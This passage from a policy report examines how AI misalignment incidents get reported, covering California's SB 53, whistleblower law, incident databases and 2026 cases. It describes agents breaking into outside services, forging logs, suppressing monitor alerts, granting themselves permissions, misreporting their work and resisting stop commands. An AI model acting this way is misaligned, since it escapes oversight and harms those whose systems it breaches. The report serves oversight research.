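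Part of the method could still be useful, because developers know many of the barriers between an agent and the outside world and could estimate the chance of an escape once one barrier had failed. After OpenAI's agents took control of the Artifactory service in June, for instance, the company could have run agents in a sealed copy of its network to see how often they went on to reach the internet. This would estimate the risk of an escape, but not the danger of what the agents might do afterwards.

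Even that estimate could badly understate the risk if it multiplied separate failure rates, because an agent that has found a way past one barrier may use what it learned to get past the next. This problem is less severe in a power station, because a storm can't learn from one failure how to cause another. The NRC's analysts allowed for failures with a common cause by assuming that about one in eight strainer failures of this kind would involve both strainers.

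AI also lacks an equivalent of the pilot, who knows when they have flown too low, may regret it and gains legal protection by reporting it. A misaligned model may conceal what it did, and in the Hugging Face attack none of the agents tried to alert a human, although a few considered it. An engineer or a monitor therefore has to notice the behaviour and report it. In this respect nuclear reporting is a closer match than aviation reporting, because people in the nuclear system report on a machine.

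Another difficulty is that developers replace AI models within months. The NRC looks for trends over ten years, in nuclear plants that run for decades on much the same design. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, and by then newer models had broken into other companies. A slow reporting system might accurately describe a model that nobody uses any more. Developers could still learn from the report about training methods they continue to use, or about a flaw in a test environment, but its value would depend on how much had changed.

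AI developers have two advantages over airlines. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a tendency in one copy is likely to be present in thousands of others. And if the developer has kept the model and its logs, it can recreate the situation and run it again. One good log is enough to run hundreds of trials in a day, whereas a pilot's near miss happens only once and NASA needs many similar reports before it can say how common a mistake is. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 break-in this way and measured how often the model carried on under different conditions.

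Replays have limits too. They may start partway through a chain of bad decisions, as Anthropic's did, and a model might detect that it is in a reconstruction. A rare behaviour may also fail to reappear. If 300 independent replays produced no repeat, the true rate in those conditions would probably be below 1%, but even 0.5% could mean many cases a day across a company's agents.

Logs would also let auditors measure under-reporting the way researchers measured it in hospitals. An auditor could search a random sample of a developer's logs for reportable behaviour and check how much of it the developer had reported. A regulator could then tell whether a low count of reports reflected good behaviour by the AI or poor reporting by the developer, provided the auditor's methods could detect the behaviour.

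### How far one report should change beliefs

A report of deception is weaker evidence when faulty tests can produce similar reports. Bayes' theorem shows by how much. In its simplest form:

odds after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a report if the model is misaligned, divided by its probability if the model is not. All the figures below are invented, and they treat misalignment as a yes-or-no matter, which it may not be.

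Suppose a developer believes there is a 5% chance that its new model is misaligned, so the odds are 1 to 19. Over a month of testing, a misaligned model would produce at least one report of apparent deception 60% of the time. A well-aligned model would do so 20% of the time, because some tests give the model false information or score it wrongly. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Receiving at least one report therefore raises the odds to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%.

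The developer then checks whether the test was at fault. Suppose a report that passes this check would appear 50% of the time if the model is misaligned and 2% of the time if it is not. The ratio is now 25, and the probability that the model is misaligned rises to about 57%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | – | 5% |
| One unchecked report | 3 | About 14% |
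| Two unchecked reports caused by the same feature of one test | About 3 | About 14% |
| Two unchecked reports from unrelated tests | 9 | About 32% |
| One report that survives a check for faults | 25 | About 57% |

A single unverified report should therefore worry the developer, but not convince it that the model is misaligned. The model is still probably fine, but a 14% chance of misalignment is high enough that a cautious company would limit the model's access while it investigated.

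The third row shows how similar copies can mislead. If 500 copies of a well-aligned model take the same faulty test, they may produce 500 similar reports, which together provide little more evidence than the first. Someone who counted the reports as independent would become almost certain that the model was misaligned. A regulator needs to know which test produced each report and how many copies took that test.

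Checking the test for faults is more useful than a second report, but the developer usually does the checking and would prefer to blame the test. In July, Anthropic attributed its break-ins mainly to operational failure, but its own later experiments undermined that explanation for Mythos 5. Outsiders can repeat the check if a report includes the original logs and the test's configuration. Otherwise, they have to decide how far to trust the company's conclusion.

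### Proposals for reporting AI near misses

In mid-2026, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted surveillance system for AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries routinely use such systems to detect problems. Researchers have proposed several for AI, mostly modeled on those in one or more of these industries.

Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 that AI developers and companies that use AI should report near misses through a system like NASA's, which is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. This could encourage individual engineers to speak up, and it would not require legislators to define misalignment first. But a pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful account of strange behaviour might reveal which model was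 involved. Engineers may also fear their employer more than the regulator, so a waiver of government fines would protect them less than it protects pilots.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) proposes a two-tier system in which reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, high-severity events and voluntary for less serious ones. It warns that broad or ambiguous duties could discourage reporting or swamp the system with poor reports. The NRC's experience supports part of this, since its mandatory reports cover listed events and are few enough for analysts to handle. However, the proposed system is designed for events after deployment, so it would miss much of what happens in training and internal use. It would also probably leave harmless deception to the voluntary tier, and the hospital studies give little reason to rely on voluntary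 reporting.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) reached a similar conclusion about medicine, where they found that voluntary reporting had led to unreported incidents and data that could not be compared. They propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, adding an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, and exploring automatic data collection. Automatic collection suits AI particularly well because a monitor could file a basic record whenever an agent used credentials nobody had given it, without waiting for an engineer to decide that the event was worth reporting. Automatic collection would still miss behaviour that no monitor recognised.

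GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reporting mandatory would avoid the weakness of voluntary schemes, but much would still depend on who judged the risk. A nuclear operator reports that its reactor shut down or that a safety system failed, and the NRC calculates how close the plant came to core damage. California law requires an AI developer to judge for itself whether a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and to report the deception only if it does. Even without a nuclear-style risk model, legislators could require developers to report listed facts, such as a forged log or a disabled monitor, and have an outside body assess the risk.

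The outside body would at first have to rely on judgement, and would dismiss most reports. The NRC screens out about 85% of the reports it receives, and NASA issues an alert for only one in 600. Those proportions are normal for a working system, so a large number of unremarkable AI reports would not by itself show that the reporting duty was too broad. But people write the reports sent to the NRC and NASA, about events they have noticed, while software could generate millions of AI reports. The body would need enough staff and computing power to group similar cases, and enough access to developers' logs to replay the few that looked serious.

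## Confidentiality, liability and the willingness to report

An American pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gains some protection from punishment. An AI developer that reports deception by its own model gets no such protection under California's law, and the report could help someone sue the developer. California tries to make reporting easier by keeping reports secret. Secrecy protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies say.

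### Who may read a finding in California

At first, only the developer's staff and any contractors they involve know about a finding. If the developer reports it, SB 53 controls who else may read it. The relevant section, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports and several related documents from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request the state's records.

| Document | Who receives it | Where it may go next |
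|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government or other state agencies |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know | The law names no further recipient |
| Report from an employee whom the law protects | The authority or manager the employee tells | The same recipients as an incident report, if the state holds it |
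| Annual report on incidents, from January 2027 | Legislature and Governor | No public-records exemption in this section |

The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass on incident reports but don't have to. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity.

The annual report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that the office has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because so few companies train frontier models. If the office reviewed two cases of deception in a year, readers would learn almost nothing from a bare count, but a useful description might identify the developer. If it reviewed none, readers couldn't tell whether the models had behaved well or the developers had decided that their models' deception didn't qualify as a reportable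 incident.

### Deception in the summaries of internal use

A large frontier developer must also send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its own frontier models internally. Cal OES explains that the summary is due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

These summaries don't depend on an incident, so they could include deception that doesn't meet all five conditions in California's definition. Since SB 53 counts evading the developer's control as a route to catastrophe, a serious assessment of internal use should discuss a model that forges logs, even if the developer concludes that no single forgery is reportable. The summaries are probably the best way for Californian officials to learn of a harmless precursor.

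A summary can leave out a lot, though. In the earlier example, a model used an employee's credentials to get extra computing time and then forged a log. The developer might write that it had found a few cases of agents misreporting their actions and judged the risk to be low. An official who read this wouldn't know about the credentials, or that the forgery had gone unnoticed for three weeks. The EU's Code of Practice at least requires companies to attach samples of what their models wrote in relevant evaluations.

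The word "any" is also a weakness, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of these assessments. They give the example of a company's summary describing "concerning deceptive behavior that doesn't result in reportable incidents", which would be of little use if it stayed inside a state agency, because the federal government has more expertise in national security and more power to act. California could share the summaries with a few federal specialists without opening them to everyone. It would need to choose them carefully, since the summaries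 may describe the weakest points in a company's monitoring and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

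The public learned of this from the *Wall Street Journal*, which quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The press accounts don't mention an incident report. If OpenAI had filed one in California, the exemption from public records law would have kept it from the public.

OpenAI probably didn't have to file a report. California's clause covers deception of the developer, and Jain's complaint was about how the model described its work to users. OpenAI could also have argued that an inaccurate account of a task didn't subvert the company's controls or materially increase catastrophic risk. In the EU, a model report would normally have been due by release, but the model was never released. If OpenAI's staff were using the model internally, the finding might have belonged in a summary to Cal OES.

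The public therefore learned more from the newspaper report than it would have from any incident report, but the newspaper still left out most of what an outside researcher would want to know. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* points out that the report didn't name them. Without the tests, scores or transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how serious the deception was.

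Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. These details could help other companies training persistent agents, which should expect the same problem if persistence and overreach tend to increase together.

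The announcement also reflected well on OpenAI, because the company had held back a product for safety reasons. A company might be less willing to volunteer a similar finding about a model it had decided to release anyway.

### What companies tell one another

Developers can also share findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, and six companies have piloted the sharing: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026, the information they share must fall into one of three categories:

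- vulnerabilities and other weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass their safeguards
- threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill in cyberattacks, help with weapons, or autonomy

None of these categories mentions deception. A tendency to lie might count as a weakness, but the brief's examples of weaknesses are all ways for people to attack or bypass a model. The third category covers what a model can do, while a developer's concern about misalignment is often about what it tends to do. A company that wanted to warn its rivals about a deceptive model could probably fit the warning into one of the categories, but the agreement doesn't clearly provide for it.

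Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to design evaluations or improve monitoring. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms and helped produce resources on misuse. The brief gives no examples or numbers, so outsiders can't tell how often companies share findings or whether any of those findings concerned misalignment.

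The events of July 2026 are not encouraging. Although OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, Anthropic began checking its own models for similar break-ins only after OpenAI's public disclosure. OpenAI may have had no useful warning to share earlier, because its leaders hadn't understood what their staff had seen.

The Forum's brief opposes broad reporting duties and argues that voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses and precursors, because a broad duty would overwhelm officials with reports and discourage companies from speaking freely. It also warns that companies would share fewer findings with each other if doing so could trigger a duty to report them to the government. That concern is reasonable, but it comes from a body whose members would have to do the reporting, and American hospitals' experience shows how much a voluntary system can miss. Governments could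 require a short factual report and still leave the detailed technical discussion to the Forum.

### Reasons to stay silent

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, shows how a company's disclosures can become evidence against it. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also cites later OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

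A regulator looking for misalignment would want a developer to publish both findings, but a lawyer at another company might now advise against publishing anything similar.

The state also relies on information that OpenAI gave it directly. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's responses to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI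 denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. No court has tested the allegations.

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) also announced a subpoena in August. In September, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company had known its agents were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Both actions concern OpenAI's conduct rather than its disclosure. Even so, Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, the companies that share the most will attract the most scrutiny.

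A company about to sell shares may also stay silent because it would rather not publish alarming news about its main product. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June. There is no public evidence that the planned listing influenced what OpenAI disclosed, and hiding a serious problem from investors could create a much larger legal risk later.

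*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists further obstacles. Reports could reveal commercial secrets to competitors, and malicious actors could exploit what they learn. For instance, an account of how an agent disabled its monitor might help someone else disable one. Developers may also withhold information unless they know that their competitors will be equally open, because the first company to report deception may appear to have the worst model. A duty to disclose test results could discourage some companies from testing thoroughly.

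### Reasons to speak

A company that doesn't report an incident may still be found out. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, citing Reuters, recounts that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 but chose not to disclose it. When Reuters reported the episode in September, OpenAI said that it hadn't considered the activity a security incident and that the activity resembled behaviour the company had already described. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had reported it publicly, and each discovery made people wonder what else the company hadn't disclosed.

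On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary disclosure scheme, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. In the most striking case, during training, an unreleased model passed an agent unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal its cheating. California's deception clause might cover this if the developer accepted that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, but OpenAI's scheme doesn't require that judgement.

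OpenAI's scheme aims to inform the public even before the company has finished investigating a case or fixed the problem, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This should reduce delays. One of the first six cases was from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. In that case, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it.

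OpenAI still decides what to publish. Employees can flag possible cases, but the company's safety and alignment teams decide what happens next. OpenAI says the six reports are not a full list of known cases and don't represent the full range of severity. Readers can therefore learn what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how common they are or whether OpenAI has withheld the most severe cases.

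A company that reports voluntarily has good reason to want the same rules for everyone. OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards, and it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 and suggested state laws could form the basis of a "national standard", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If every developer had to report deception, reporting it would reflect less on any one company. Common rules could also favour large companies that already have the staff to comply.

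### When silence is cheaper

A simple calculation shows why a company might disclose a break-in but conceal a forged log. Suppose it considers only money. Disclosure costs D, and if it stays silent, there is a probability q that someone else will expose the event, at a higher cost H. The company saves money by disclosing if:

D < q × H

As an invented example, suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $20 million in legal fees and lost business (D), and hiding one that later comes out costs $100 million (H). A victim of a break-in has its own records, so the chance of the incident coming out (q) might be 60%. Silence would then cost $60 million on average, so the company should disclose. Only the company's staff can see a forged log, so q might be 2%. Silence would then cost $2 million on average, a tenth of the cost of disclosure.

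California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly change this. Even if the law required a report and the company were certain to pay the full fine once exposed, the expected cost of silence would rise only from $2 million to $2.02 million. Two other changes would matter more. Disclosure would be cheaper than silence if legal protection cut the cost of disclosure to $1 million. It would also be cheaper if employees could safely report concerns and this raised q to 25%, because the expected cost of silence would then be $25 million.

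Financial incentives suggest that companies need more encouragement to report harmless precursors than to report break-ins, because outsiders are unlikely to discover the precursors. But companies don't decide purely on money, and some staff will insist on disclosure because they think it is right.

Keeping reports confidential also makes disclosure less risky for companies, but it removes a check on the reports' accuracy. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, outside experts and employees of rival companies used the public facts to ask how hard the agents' environment had been to escape and whether there had been earlier warnings. A state official reading a short confidential report might not have thought of these questions. Litigation can reveal more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's lawsuit could produce a fuller account through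 discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public.

### Safe harbours and the problem of negligence

Under a safe harbour, a report made in good faith doesn't count against the reporter, or counts less. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. However, a careless company could use its report to avoid liability. How far it could do so depends on whether the law protects only the report or also the conduct it describes.

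Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, mainly protects the report itself. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or demand it in discovery. The same would apply to material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. The developer would remain liable for the reported event if someone proved the case with independently obtained information. The model's original logs would probably remain available as evidence, because the developer didn't create them for the report.

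Under such a law, California could still cite OpenAI's public blog posts, but not a confidential report to the Secretary of Commerce. A victim might struggle to use the independent route, because people who don't know that an event happened can't ask for its logs. The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using the reported information to regulate the developer or to bring an enforcement action against it. The exceptions are responding to a risk to public safety or national security and enforcing the reporting duty itself. An agency that learned from a report that a company had ignored repeated warnings might be able to contain the danger but not punish the company, so the objection about negligence has some force against the bill.

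A proposed reporting programme at the US Department of Defense offers much less protection. A contractor that reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*. Officials could still act if they had any other evidence. This would do little to shield negligent contractors, but it may not persuade a nervous one to report.

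An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would protect the conduct itself. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that SB 3444 would limit lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. A merely negligent company could escape liability for a disaster. Encouraging candour about a model's behaviour requires far less protection than this, and a company could qualify with general safety reports that omitted the relevant warning.

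Legislators could reduce the problem by limiting the protection to prompt and accurate reports of events that caused no serious harm, much as the FAA limits its waiver for pilots. Congress could also let regulators use reports to order repairs but not to impose fines. A developer that hid the event, falsified the report or ignored the order would lose its protection.

### Names, recipients and delays

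Removing a company's name from incident reports can protect its reputation. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving anonymous reports to other developers and outside experts, while government bodies with good security would normally receive the names, so officials could still pursue a negligent company. But readers may recognise the company from the tests described in a report, and removing those details would make the report less useful.

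Another option is to send reports to a body that can't punish anyone, as pilots do when they write to NASA. California partly separates reporting from enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to file one. However, the office may pass reports to "appropriate state agencies", so developers can't assume that the Attorney General will never see them. A stricter separation might produce franker reports, but the recipient might then learn of serious negligence and be unable to tell anyone who could stop it. The law would need an exception for continuing danger, with limits clear enough for companies to predict when it applied.

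Delayed publication suits findings that attackers could use. The developer would tell the government at once and repair the weakness, and the details would become public later. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that companies could file a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. A delay shields negligent developers only until publication, so the law should set the publication date in advance. Developers replace models within months, so a delay of several years would make the report much less useful to other companies.

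### Employees who are worried about a model

Whistleblower protection helps the state learn of findings a company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns with the Attorney General, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Developers must set up internal channels for such concerns, and employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

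The protection can apply even if the company has broken no law. Employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw a model forging logs could argue that the company was creating such a danger by continuing to run the model with the same access, without having to show that the forgery was a critical safety incident.

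This lets the employee make some of the judgements that SB 53 otherwise leaves to the company. The employee could reasonably believe that the danger was substantial even if the company's lawyers disagreed. But the belief must concern a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. An employee who reported the model's lies only because they seemed odd and outsiders ought to know about them would be taking a legal risk.

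SB 53 also limits protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would normally qualify, but the engineer who maintained the computers and first noticed the false log entry might not. The law does not list journalists among the people employees may safely tell. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the Californian and European rules to staff at AI companies, who may otherwise not know what protection they have.

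A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, it would protect employees and contractors who reported a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI posed to public safety, public health or national security. The report wouldn't have to involve a breach of the law or a danger on the scale of SB 53's catastrophes. The engineer with the forged log would have a better case under this bill, especially if managers had seen the evidence and done nothing. They would still need to explain why a few hours of stolen computing time pointed to a real danger.

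## What incident databases and outside investigators find

Employees can reveal only what they have seen, and may risk their jobs by doing so. People with no connection to a developer also gather evidence of AI misbehaviour from news stories, users' posts and their own tests. Databases built from news contain very few cases of misalignment, while users' posts contain hundreds, though most are minor and hard to verify. Outside testers and journalists uncovered some of the most serious incidents of 2026, but they could see little of what models did inside the companies that made them.

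### What the public databases contain

Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database. Its editors review the submissions, look for further cases and group all reports of one event under a single incident number. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the same incidents by cause, harm and type of risk. One of its 24 types of risk is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes misbehaviour caused by reward hacking. In July 2026 the AI Incident Database showed such classifications for 988 incidents. It listed 261 as failures or limitations of an AI system, and 253 of those came under "lack of capability or robustness". At most eight incidents, or 0.8%,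 can therefore have been classed as an AI pursuing its own goals. The number may be lower, because the eight also include any incidents classed under three other types.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives a larger total of 1,600 classified incidents, but says that nobody has completed a systematic validation of the classifier. It also reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That level of agreement is adequate for large categories such as fraud, but in a category with at most eight cases, a handful of mistakes could double the total or reduce it to zero.

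The OECD's monitor, *AIM*, has far more entries because software collects them from a news feed. It listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards at the end of October 2026. The hazards include Poland's purchase of military drones and a warning from Elon Musk about future cryptocurrency thefts. Labels on each entry describe the industry, the type of harm and how independently the system acts, but none on recent entries shows whether a system acted against human aims, so a comparable share can't be calculated. The autonomy label is no substitute, because the Polish drones and smart glasses that help students cheat in exams both have the highest level.

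A third collection supports the same conclusion. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, lists its six most common types of risk. AI systems pursuing their own goals are not on the list, so that type's share can be no higher than the sixth type's 5.92%.

### Why news coverage misses early signs

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that journalists favour events that are novel or emotive, involve a human story or do measurable harm. An incident in which a model forges a log to hide its use of computing time has few of these features, and it happens where no journalist can see it. Only about 2% of incidents in the AI Incident Database happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

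Journalists may not cover an incident even when it affects the public, and if they do, the coverage may never reach a database. Daniel Atherton, who works on the AI Incident Database, told TIME that global reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience.

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that were added to the database between May and July 2026. Scams account for 27 and political manipulation for 25. Another 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity, but in at least six of those, people misused or manipulated an AI system. One looks more like misalignment. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. This happened in February but entered the database in May at the earliest.

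Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because he noticed reports about an election there and then searched local news for earlier cases. A sudden rise in entries about misalignment could likewise result from an editor searching for them.

### Collecting users' own reports

People who use AI agents often post screenshots when something strange happens. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, searched these posts for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobedience without concealment. Their method has four steps:

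1. They collected posts on X that mentioned AI along with either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour was a likelier explanation than an ordinary mistake. It gave 895 posts at least 5.
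4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and excluded experiments, which left 698 incidents.

Most of the evidence was moderate. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not appear to call for such a post.

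Several other incidents resemble what developers have seen in their own models. Claude wrote a message authorising itself to publish a website, published it, and then claimed the user had written the message. A Gemini agent edited a configuration file to give itself permission to change files. Another agent lost access to a chat service, so it took over a different agent's account and continued posting.

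Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified. The incidents that did the most damage were often the weakest evidence of scheming. One agent deleted a company's entire online infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work, but it may have misunderstood its task. A rule that selected incidents by harm would include that one and miss the one involving forged authorisation.

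### How reliable the counts are

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine language models' ratings with the experts' consensus. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus. The higher score does not show that the model was better than an expert, because the consensus was usually an average of two ratings, which contains less random error than either rating and is therefore easier to match.

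The test was also too small to measure false positives. Claude accepted 895 of the 183,420 posts it scored, or about 0.5%. If it had wrongly accepted 0.2% of the posts it scored, about 367 of those 895 would be false positives, and a sample of 52 posts cannot distinguish an error rate of 0.2% from zero. The researchers reduced the risk by telling the model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt and to give lower scores to jokes and promotional posts. They also reviewed the highest-scoring incidents themselves. A convincing fake screenshot could still get through, although the researchers consider links to shared chats impossible to fake.

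The method also misses many real cases. Users may not notice a deception, or their employers may forbid them to post about it. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, so the data are less informative about agents in hospitals or government offices.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of the subject does not fully explain the increase. But companies released several popular agents during those months, so users may have given agents more work, and more chances to misbehave, without any change in the rate of misbehavior. To check whether that rate changed, the researchers would need to know how many times people used the agents, and only the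 companies can provide that information.

The Centre continues this monitoring as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) calls this a record pace. But July's figure is 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the earlier study. Unless the method has changed, June was unusually quiet and July returned to the level of early spring.

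The OECD's monitor also recorded the Observatory's July findings. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists more than 300 cases as one incident because the findings reached the monitor through a news story.

### Cases that outsiders found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute found misbehaviour by running its own tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid reported that its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays a Guardian article, appears to describe the same episode. It identifies the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and says they conducted a hacking campaign against real people.

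Unlike users' posts, these tests yield a rate, because the institute knows how many runs had no such actions. The agents misbehaved in about 8% of 122 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and it could be very different in ordinary use. But a government body measured it, on models from two competing companies, and neither company had control over whether the finding was recorded.

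Reuters revealed the takeover of the German website about four months after it happened, but OpenAI already knew about it. Mission Local notes that California's SB 53 did not cover this incident either. Without the press, the public might never have learned of it.

Victims are a less dependable source of incident reports because they may not notice a breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, but when Anthropic contacted two of the organisations its models had breached, neither had noticed the breach.

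METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

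The sources of the 44 cases show how much outsiders depend on developers:

| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's tests of models that companies had shared with it | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

In every case, a developer had either disclosed the behaviour or given METR the model. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, so it doesn't show that its models behave worst. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

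### Checking developers against outside evidence

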